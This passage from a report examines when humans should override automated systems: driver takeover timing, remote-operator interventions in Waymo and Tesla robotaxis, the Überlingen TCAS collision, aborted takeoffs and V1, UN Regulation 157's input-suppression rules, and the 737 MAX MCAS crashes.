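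Crash rates are more useful for comparing conditions within one experiment. Liang and colleagues cite a study by Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) that tested drivers with 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds left after their first deliberate input. Four seconds was the shortest time that kept the share of drivers who crashed within the researchers' limit. A driver who takes control with only two seconds left may be unable to avoid the hazard even after responding promptly.

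Nor does control become steady at the first input. Sun and colleagues concentrate on the first few seconds after a takeover, when the driver's understanding of the scene is still changing quickly. They built a computer model of a driver in this period with three human limitations:

- **Uncertain distances.** The driver misjudges how far away other vehicles are, and the errors grow with distance up to a maximum.
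- **Fear of things that loom.** The driver gives extra weight to objects that are rapidly getting bigger in view.
- **Delay.** The driver's hands and feet carry out a decision a fraction of a second after the driver makes it.

These limitations help explain why a car may weave after a takeover. Suppose the car is drifting left and the driver decides to steer right. By the time the wheel turns, the car has drifted further, so the driver decides to steer harder. The stronger correction takes effect when the car is already coming back, and carries it too far to the right. An experienced driver normally anticipates the delay, but this is harder for a driver who has only just looked up.

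Sun and colleagues tested the model with 41 drivers, using a vehicle connected to a simulation. One version updated its estimate of each driver's limitations from their first movements. It predicted more of the hazardous takeovers than a version with fixed settings, and predicted them earlier. A car might use such predictions to help a struggling driver instead of withdrawing completely when they first touch the wheel, but the predictions are hard to make. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to classify control as good or bad in a three-second window, which scored only 64% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

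### How much warning to give

Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between the time budget and the outcome of a takeover as an upside-down U. If the budget is much shorter than the driver needs, the driver over-reacts or crashes. A longer budget gives the driver time to understand the scene, and the outcome improves. Beyond some point, more time slowly makes the outcome worse, because the takeover becomes inefficient and uncomfortable. A driver who gets a request long before any hazard is visible may also take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

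Liang and colleagues proposed this curve from their reading of the literature, and nobody has yet measured its shape. The left side has better support than the right. They expect only a moderate decline after the peak, with safety staying high, so a long time budget would mainly reduce comfort and efficiency. Even that reduction is uncertain, because in one study they cite, older drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

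Researchers have also rarely tested long time budgets. Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments and the budget each supports, from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, that budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the researchers never reached a point where more time made things worse. Only one of the 11 tested a budget longer than 15 seconds.

A single budget is unlikely to suit everyone, so Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive one:

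time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time that should remain for the manoeuvre once the driver has begun to act. They calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds from ten of the tabulated experiments, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But this average has the same weakness as the table, because the recommended budgets depend on which ones the researchers happened to test. One experiment with a 15-second budget has a buffer of almost 12 seconds, and without it the average would be about 5.3 seconds.

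The slowest driver in the experiment by Melcher and colleagues took 6.7 seconds to take over at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second. The fixed 7-second warning that many experimenters use would have left this driver 0.3 seconds, or 8 metres, to avoid the hazard, and the median driver 3.5 seconds, or 97 metres. Under the proposal, a car that correctly predicted the slowest driver's takeover time and added a 4-second buffer would have given the warning 10.7 seconds ahead, nearly 300 metres from the hazard. With only 7 seconds available, the slowest driver might have hurried, but would then have had less time to look around.

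The same calculation gives the fastest driver, who took 1.4 seconds, a time budget of only 5.4 seconds. Shortening the warning like this is riskier, because if the car expects 1.4 seconds and the driver takes 3.5, less than 2 seconds remain for the manoeuvre. It makes sense only if long warnings do real harm, and the evidence for that is thin. It would be safer to set a generous minimum warning time and use predictions only to lengthen it.

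Predicting takeover time is also difficult. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, modelled it from drivers' characteristics, awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity. The best model was wrong by 0.88 seconds on average. A 4-second buffer can cover an error of that size, but the model used some information available only during the takeover, such as how drivers looked at their mirrors. A car would have to predict the time before requesting the takeover, so it would probably do worse.

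Adaptive budgets also work only for hazards that the car can predict. Liang limits the proposal to planned takeovers, such as those at the end of a motorway section, before roadworks or ahead of severe weather. If the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, there may be no time for enough warning, and the car needs an automatic response. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers of its conditionally automated cars ten seconds to take over. Other systems have given much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles that drifted out of their lanes after requesting a takeover only about half a second beforehand. That is less than the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' 129 experiments.

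### Staged hazards and the missing comparison

Participants don't feel in danger in a simulator, so they may respond more slowly than they would on a road, and they may try manoeuvres that would frighten them in a real car. Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 experiments, only five of which used real cars. They argue that the simulator results may still show which conditions make drivers respond faster or slower, even if the exact times are wrong.

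Most participants also expect something to happen during the drive. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, often with repeated takeovers, and drivers took over about a second faster the second time. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for six months may be less prepared than any of these participants. But an owner who has practised taking over in ordinary traffic may do better than a participant who is new to the controls.

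Nearly all this evidence concerns takeovers that the car requested. Of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from requested takeovers, and the rest came from critical events that the driver had to respond to. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out voluntary takeovers like the one in Mountain View.

In the BMW experiment, Gold and colleagues compared people who took over from automation with people who had been driving manually. This comparison shows how automation affects a driver's readiness. To judge the effect of the takeover itself, they would have needed a third group in which the car responded to the wreck.

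By a rough calculation, this group might have done well. At 120 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in 5 seconds. If it had braked firmly at 5 metres per second squared from the moment of the alert, it would have stopped in 111 metres, 56 metres before the wreck. The drivers who braked did so after about 2 seconds, when they had already travelled 69 metres, so they needed to brake harder to stop in time.

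Stopping in a motorway lane can cause a crash from behind, so Gold and colleagues criticised drivers who did it unnecessarily. A driver who checked the middle lane before moving into it would have done better than a car that could only stop, but one who didn't check might have done worse. The middle lane was always empty in this experiment, so changing lanes without checking never led to a crash.

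## Remote operators who intervened in robotaxis

Unlike the drivers in those simulators, the person who steps in when a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) gets into difficulty may be hundreds of miles away, looking at a screen. Companies publish little about how often this happens or how well it goes, but US crash reports and a federal investigation describe a few interventions that went wrong. In one, a remote worker's mistaken answer led a car to pass a stopped school bus. In three others, a remote driver hit something.

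### What a remote operator sees, and how late

Much of the public information about remote operators comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Six replied that their staff give only remote assistance, which the vehicle can reject. Tesla was the only company whose remote staff sometimes drive. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that Aurora's driverless lorries make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers their request.

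Motional's reply describes a typical request for assistance. When the car meets something odd, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. Motional's agents see the scene through the car's outside cameras and sensors. Zoox's agents can also hear sound from the car's microphones and see its planned next move.

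Video reaches remote operators late, and their instructions take time to get back to the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that the companies' average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and that May Mobility's worst case was 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver with that delay would see a wall ahead as 1.3 metres further away than it was. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

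When a remote agent only gives advice, the transmission delay is a small part of the wait for an answer. In its reply, Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, while an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before the agent responds.

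Lack of context is probably a bigger problem than delay. At Waymo, software gives each agent the next request from any car that needs help, and the agent then returns to the pool, so agents do not follow particular cars. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. An agent who has just received a request knows as little about the previous half-minute as a driver who has just looked up from a tablet, and the agent cannot turn round to check what is behind. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, so they could be tempted to answer before they have looked properly.

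### The wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended its stop arms, the folding signs that tell other drivers to wait. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used video to work out what happened next. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

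1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other cars drove past the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car drove past the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind did the same.

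There was no crash, but the car had been right to stop, and it drove on after a human gave it false information. The opposite mistake would have been much less dangerous, because a car that waits for a bus with its signals off only holds up traffic for a while.

The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer. Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The first explanation seems unlikely because the Waymo agents without American licences are in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The second also seems unlikely because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture that was a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. One guess is that the agent may have seen other cars passing the bus and concluded that its signals were off.

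When the NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026, it expected to publish a final report in 12 to 24 months, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The safeguard probably works better when the car's own sensors can detect the danger, as in Waymo's example of a car that delays taking a suggested path because it has spotted a cyclist about to cross it. In Austin, the car requested help interpreting the bus's signals, so it had little to check the answer against. The road ahead may well have been clear, in which case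 a system that checks for collisions would have found nothing dangerous in the advice.

### Waymo cars that passed school buses without being told to

Waymo's cars also handled school buses badly without human intervention. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to Waymo in November 2025, cited 19 occasions on which the Austin school district had documented a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped bus. The district's count had reached 24 by the following January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who researches the safety of self-driving cars, roughly estimated that the company's record on this was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

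Waymo traced many of these incidents to its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software included a feature that kept cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

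This history makes it less certain what the car would have done in the January case if the agent had not answered. It might have waited until the bus folded in its stop arms, or it might have set off anyway, as others had. Waiting seems more likely, since Waymo had finished installing a correction for the fault on 17 November, eight weeks earlier. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had been adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo installed it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

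The number of later incidents that followed a wrong answer from a remote agent is not public. If there were many, better driving software would not have prevented them. Agents may also have given correct answers that kept other cars waiting behind school buses, but nobody reports those cases because no violation occurred. When software passes school buses as often as Waymo's did, a human check could prevent more violations than it causes.

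### Three Teslas that remote drivers crashed

Tesla told Markey in its reply that its remote operators may drive a car only after trying everything else. They can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot go faster than 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to arrive.

In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin stopped at the side of a street and would not move forward. The safety monitor, an employee riding in the car, asked for help. A remote operator took over, sped up and turned left, and the car went "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence", according to the federal crash report quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). The car was going 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries but was not hospitalized, according to *Tesla Reveals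 New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

The second crash, also in Austin, happened in January 2026. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) reproduces Tesla's report to the government. A safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator took over while the car was stopped. The operator then drove straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre. The car had no passengers, and Tesla reported no injuries.

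In May 2026 a Tesla stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston and needed help to get out. While a remote operator was recovering it, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, causing minor damage. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* found this in crash reports that became public in the summer. The number of interventions by remote operators may have risen since, because *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted five in the crash data available in late November.

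Unlike the drivers in the simulators, none of these operators faced an approaching hazard. The cars had stopped, so the operators could have studied the scene for a minute before touching the controls. The crashes look more like failures to see obstacles than failures to react in time, although Tesla has not published what the operators could see or how delayed the images were. A human at the wheel would normally notice a fence or a barricade, but might also have missed a tree stump hidden in grass.

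The speed limit reduced the damage, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. A car that hits a fence at 30 mph has about 14 times the energy of one that hits it at 8 mph.

### What it would have cost to leave the cars alone

When a Waymo test driver hit a motorcyclist in Mountain View in 2018, the company needed a simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The Tesla collisions need no simulation, because the cars were stopped and would not have hit anything if the remote operators had left them there. Leaving them there would have caused delay, obstructed the road and created some risk of another vehicle running into them.

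In the two Austin cases, leaving the car stopped would probably have done little harm. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car had passengers and that each had a safety monitor behind the wheel. If so, the monitor could have driven the car away with a full view of the fence or the barricade. The July takeover injured somebody and damaged a car, and may have saved only a short wait, so it almost certainly did more harm than good. The January crash did less damage, but that takeover was hardly worth it either. The Houston car was blocking a dead-end road, where waiting for a Tesla employee would have inconvenienced few people, though the 2 mph bump did little harm.

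A stuck robotaxi can do much more harm elsewhere. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes how hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in junctions and blocked emergency vehicles during a blackout in San Francisco. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. In cases like these, even a clumsy remote driver who scraped a few cars might have done more good than harm.

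Waymo has no remote drivers. For cars that stop next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Remote agents can often get a car to move just by giving it advice. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

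Some newer robotaxis will be harder to drive manually. Tesla put its Cybercab into service in Austin in September 2026, and it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A police officer cannot simply get in and drive it off a junction, so failing to intervene remotely has worse consequences.

### The figures that companies keep secret

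Nobody can calculate how often remote interventions do harm without knowing how many there are. Markey asked the seven companies how often their remote staff hold sessions with vehicles, and what proportion of sessions change what the vehicle does. All seven refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests is little evidence about its software, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to disclosing the proportion of sessions that changed what the vehicle did. A remote agent could have helped or harmed a trip only in those sessions.

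Staffing figures give only a very loose upper limit on how many requests Waymo's remote agents handle. With 70 agents on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week. If each request took 30 seconds and agents worked without pause, they could handle 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars make about 400,000 paid trips in that time, so the limit is three or four requests per trip, but the actual number could be a tenth or a thousandth of that.

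Error rates are just as scarce. Motional said remote assistance had never played a part in a crash or near miss involving its cars. Waymo samples its agents' work for mistakes and immediately withdraws the certification of those who make them, so it must have some idea how often they are wrong, but it has not published a figure. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

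The crash rate for Tesla's remote driving is unknown because there is no figure for how many times its operators have driven a car remotely. Three crashes in 30 such drives would be a rate of 10%, and three in 3,000 would be 0.1%. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this can't be used to work out the rate, because companies file these reports only after a crash and so leave out remote drives that freed a stuck car without trouble.

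By Electrek's count, a remote operator was driving in three of Tesla's 22 reported robotaxi crashes. Tesla describes remote driving as a rare last resort, so operators must have driven a tiny fraction of the distance. Even if they had driven 1% of it, they would have crashed about 16 times as often per mile as the cars did under automated control. Part of that gap would arise because operators take over in places where the car got stuck. Still, the gap suggests that remote driving is much riskier per mile than letting a Tesla drive itself where it can.

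In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and to provide video of any remote assistance during incidents in which a car passed one. NHTSA could use the answers to calculate how often the cars passed stopped buses and how many of those incidents involved a remote agent. To calculate how often agents were wrong, it would also need the number of times they answered questions about buses correctly, which the request did not specifically ask for. When the agency opened its new inquiry in November 2026, it marked even the total number of incidents as confidential.

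## Rules in aviation and driving that limit when a human may override

The test drivers and remote operators in the previous sections decided for themselves whether to step in, but regulators have made some of these decisions in advance. Airline pilots must follow a collision-avoidance computer even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Above a certain speed on the runway, they must normally take off even if something has gone wrong. Under a UN regulation, a car that is driving itself may weaken the driver's steering or braking input if that input would cause a crash.

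### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate how soon each aircraft will be at its closest. If one is on a threatening course, a voice first announces "traffic, traffic" so that the pilots look for it. If the threat remains, TCAS issues a spoken instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory, and the pilots carry it out.

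When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their advice. The first to choose a direction transmits its choice to the other, which must then choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identification numbers determines which one switches. The pilots have no part in this exchange, but it keeps the aircraft apart only if they follow the advice.

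On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with a crew of two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
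|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb", as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | The pilot begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew tell Zurich about their TCAS descent |
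| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

The Tupolev crew had started to follow the controller's instruction to descend before TCAS gave them one, so obeying TCAS would have meant reversing the manoeuvre. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot who was flying pulled back slightly, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but he pushed the nose down again after the controller repeated his instruction. The controller also told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

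The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision and would have passed well below. The TCAS plan would also have worked. At the descent rates in the BFU report, the Boeing would have descended roughly 700 feet in 36 seconds even without the instruction to descend faster. It would have missed the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed level, and by more if the Tupolev had climbed.

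A controller who steps in at this stage can easily cause this, because he doesn't know which direction TCAS has chosen for each aircraft. If he picks a direction for one of them, he has about an even chance of contradicting TCAS. The Boeing crew didn't tell Zurich they were descending until 23 seconds after their advisory.

BFU listed the crew's descent against the advisory and the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time as immediate causes. It also blamed rules it found incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguous international rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret the required response differently.

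EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was already preparing a bulletin about this danger when the collision happened. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) told all crews to follow resolution advisories. In its first example, a controller gave an avoiding instruction opposite to an advisory. In five of its seven examples, crews responded inadequately and made the situation less safe.

The German investigators concluded that the only acceptable procedure was for crews to follow the advisory without delay and tell the controller that they were doing so, because checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, clarified its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.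 A controller who learns that a crew is responding to an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes that American pilots gave TCAS priority before ICAO agreed.

Pilots can still refuse a TCAS advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into a mountain. Version 7.1 of TCAS is also better than earlier versions at detecting when one crew is flying against its advisory and reversing the advice to both crews.

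### Aborted takeoffs and decision speed

Takeoff is the best-studied case of a process that becomes more dangerous to stop than to continue. Pilots usually fly the takeoff themselves, so aborting one is not normally an override of an automated system, but software tasks can also reach a point where stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

The limit is the decision speed, V1. It is the highest speed at which the pilots can take the first action to stop, such as braking, and still stop within the distance available. It is also the lowest speed at which they can lose an engine and still take off safely in the distance available. The crew calculate V1 before each takeoff from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, and one pilot calls it out when they reach it. The name is slightly misleading, because the crew must make the decision before they reach V1.

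Some invented but realistic numbers show why. Suppose an aircraft accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, needs 2 seconds to change from full thrust to full braking, and then slows at 3 metres per second squared. Its V1 is 140 knots, or 72 metres per second. The distance it needs is:

distance to reach V1 + distance during the change + distance to brake = 1,297 + 144 + 864 = 2,305 metres

If the runway is exactly that long, an abort that begins at V1 stops the aircraft at the last metre. An abort that begins only 2.6 seconds later, at 150 knots, needs 2,635 metres, and the aircraft leaves the end of the runway at about 87 knots (160 km/h).

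The overrun is this bad because the aircraft uses more runway as it speeds up during the delay and then needs more to stop, since braking distance rises with the square of the speed.

Suppose the same aircraft loses an engine at 150 knots and its pilots continue. The aircraft needs 155 knots to lift off. Its acceleration falls to 0.8 metres per second squared, so it gains the last 5 knots in just over 3 seconds and about 250 metres, which leaves more than 500 metres of runway. The pilots still have to fly with a failed engine, but crews train for this and the aircraft's designers have to allow for it.

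Pilots need a stronger reason to abandon a takeoff as the aircraft speeds up. At low speed, they may stop for almost any warning. Near V1, the takeoff decision speed, they stop only for serious problems such as a fire or a failed engine. Above V1, they stop only if they doubt that the aircraft can fly.

Pilots often broke this rule in the accidents that American investigators studied. In a 1990 special investigation, the NTSB warned that crews facing something unusual may abort a takeoff at high speed unnecessarily or do it badly. Soon afterwards, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, produced a training aid that analysed 74 overruns after aborted takeoffs between 1959 and 1990. More than half of the aborts began above V1, and only about a quarter involved any loss of engine thrust. According to the training aid, about 80% of the overruns were avoidable,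 most of them by continuing the takeoff.

These figures cover only aborts that ended in overruns. *Factors Affecting Pilot Decision-Making in Rejected Takeoffs* (1990), a paper that discusses the NTSB's investigation, states that most high-speed aborts end without incident. Without knowing how many there were, nobody can calculate how often a high-speed abort ends in an overrun. The figures also leave out pilots who should have stopped but took off and crashed. The 80% depends on hindsight, because investigators can establish from the wreckage that a bang was only a burst tyre, while the crew had to guess the cause.

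In two well-known cases, the captain took control from another pilot to stop a takeoff. Flight Safety Foundation (1991) describes a Boeing 737 taking off from a wet runway at New York's LaGuardia Airport in 1989. The first officer was flying when the crew heard a bang and a rumbling noise. The captain took over and aborted the takeoff, but the aircraft ran off the runway into Bowery Bay and two passengers died. *Rejecting a takeoff after V1* (2010), a study of why pilots still do this, opens with a Boeing 747 in Frankfurt in 1993. There was a loud bang just before the aircraft reached the speed at which the pilots would have raised the nose. The aircraft swung left, and the captain took control and decided to stop.

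Their decision to stop is understandable. A bang seems to need an immediate response, and staying on the ground feels safer than taking off in a damaged aircraft, as it usually is at low speed.

Aborting a takeoff before V1 does not guarantee a safe stop either. In 1978 a Continental Airlines DC-10 in Los Angeles aborted just before its V1 of 156 knots and still overran the runway, according to the NTSB's *Continental Air Lines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-10-10, N68045* (1979). V1 assumes a certain level of braking, and burst tyres or a wet runway can make the real braking much weaker. In 1988 another DC-10 overran in Dallas, injuring eight people. The NTSB's *Brake Performance of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10-30/40* reports that its brakes failed at only 36% of the design requirement. The certification tests had used only new brakes, which are stronger than worn ones.

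### Automated lane keeping and the driver's input

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers cars that keep to their lane and control their speed on motorway-type roads without the driver's input. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Since January 2023, it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over (a "transition demand"). It keeps driving and switches off any film or game on its built-in screens. Within 4 seconds it must escalate the warning, which must then include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration, unless the car is standing still. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre at least 10 seconds after the first warning.

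In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car stops itself. It turns on the hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The car should stop in the least risky place it can reach. That might be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes safely, but otherwise it stops in its own lane. It must then stay stopped until a human intervenes.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres during the 10-second warning and another 163 metres while it brakes to a stop. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway section, the regulation requires the car to give the warning early enough to leave room for both distances. The slowest driver in the experiment by Melcher and colleagues, who took 6.7 seconds, would have had 3.3 seconds left before the car began to stop itself.

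The car cannot guarantee the driver 10 seconds to take over when a hazard is unexpected. The regulation requires a car approved for 130 km/h to detect hazards at least 150 metres ahead. At that speed it covers 150 metres in just over 4 seconds, too little time for a 10-second handover, but it can stop within about 130 metres by braking at 5 metres per second squared. The regulation therefore requires the car to make an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent, without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, the car may also begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately.

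The driver can take over without a request, but the regulation limits what counts as an override:

- **Steering** overrides the system if the driver turns the wheel hard enough and for long enough. The regulation sets no figures. The manufacturer chooses the thresholds, which must vary with the driver's attentiveness, for example whether they are looking at the road or the mirrors, and justifies them to the approval authority.
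- **Braking** overrides the system's speed control if the driver brakes harder than the car is already braking. If the driver isn't holding the wheel, the car doesn't switch off its steering but issues a transition demand.
- **The off switch** needs protection against accidental use, such as a double press, and the driver must have hold of the wheel.

These conditions prevent a driver from overriding the system by knocking the wheel while reaching for a drink, or by stamping on the brake without being ready to steer. They do not prevent deliberate overrides that are a bad idea.

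Another paragraph allows the car to reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any control if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. The car may also delay switching off automated driving during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. Both provisions are optional, so a manufacturer can build a car that always follows the driver's input.

In the Mountain View crash, Waymo's software was tracking the motorcyclist when the test driver moved towards him. A car with input suppression could have resisted the steering for a second or two, until the motorcycle had passed, if it had recognised the danger in time. The regulation targets this kind of override, in which a human takes over and is about to hit something they haven't seen, but it did not exist then and would not apply on a city street.

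The regulation's introduction nevertheless says the driver can "always" override the system "at any time", which is hard to reconcile with the paragraph on suppression. In May 2026 Britain proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" there, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Some conflict would remain, because the car may delay deactivation too.

Amendments since 2023 have mostly dealt with matters other than override. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists supplements on data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, and none of their summaries mentions the override rules. A separate regulation on fully automated driving may bring a bigger change. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that countries adopted it in June 2026, and CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports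 that officials expect it to come into force in January 2027. Under a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation would no longer have to follow No. 157.

Regulation No. 157 could also help researchers because it requires the car to record each time it reduces or suppresses a driver's input, and each time the driver overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating. With camera footage of the same moments, investigators could check whether the suppressed inputs would have caused collisions, which California's old disengagement reports did not allow.

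### When the automation is wrong

The obvious objection to these rules is that automation sometimes makes errors that only a human can correct. The Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest example. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

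The pilots were allowed to override MCAS, and tried to. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times with switches on the control column, but it kept reactivating. Pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The Ethiopian crew cut its power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

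The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They overrode MCAS by cutting power to the trim and landed safely. A rule requiring pilots to trust MCAS would have forbidden the override that saved everyone on board.

But a rule against overriding can be right even if the automation makes mistakes, so the MAX does not show that crews should be free to ignore TCAS. As a hypothetical example, suppose that pilots who ignored advisories would avoid a collision in 10% of the cases where TCAS was wrong, but cause one in 50% of the cases where it was right. Ignoring TCAS would then help only if it were wrong more than 83% of the time (0.5/(0.1 + 0.5)). The same reasoning applies whenever humans have less information than the system and no time to get more. On the MAX, by contrast, MCAS was wrong every time it activated after the sensor failed, and cutting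 its power early enough saved the aircraft.

The three rules also leave different amounts of room for human judgement. Under the TCAS rule, the system's advice takes priority over the controller's instructions, so the controller loses authority over the aircraft's path for perhaps half a minute. The pilots keep full control and can refuse advice that would fly them into the ground. The V1 rule limits when a captain may abandon a takeoff. It gives no machine any authority, and a captain who believes the aircraft cannot fly may still stop after V1.

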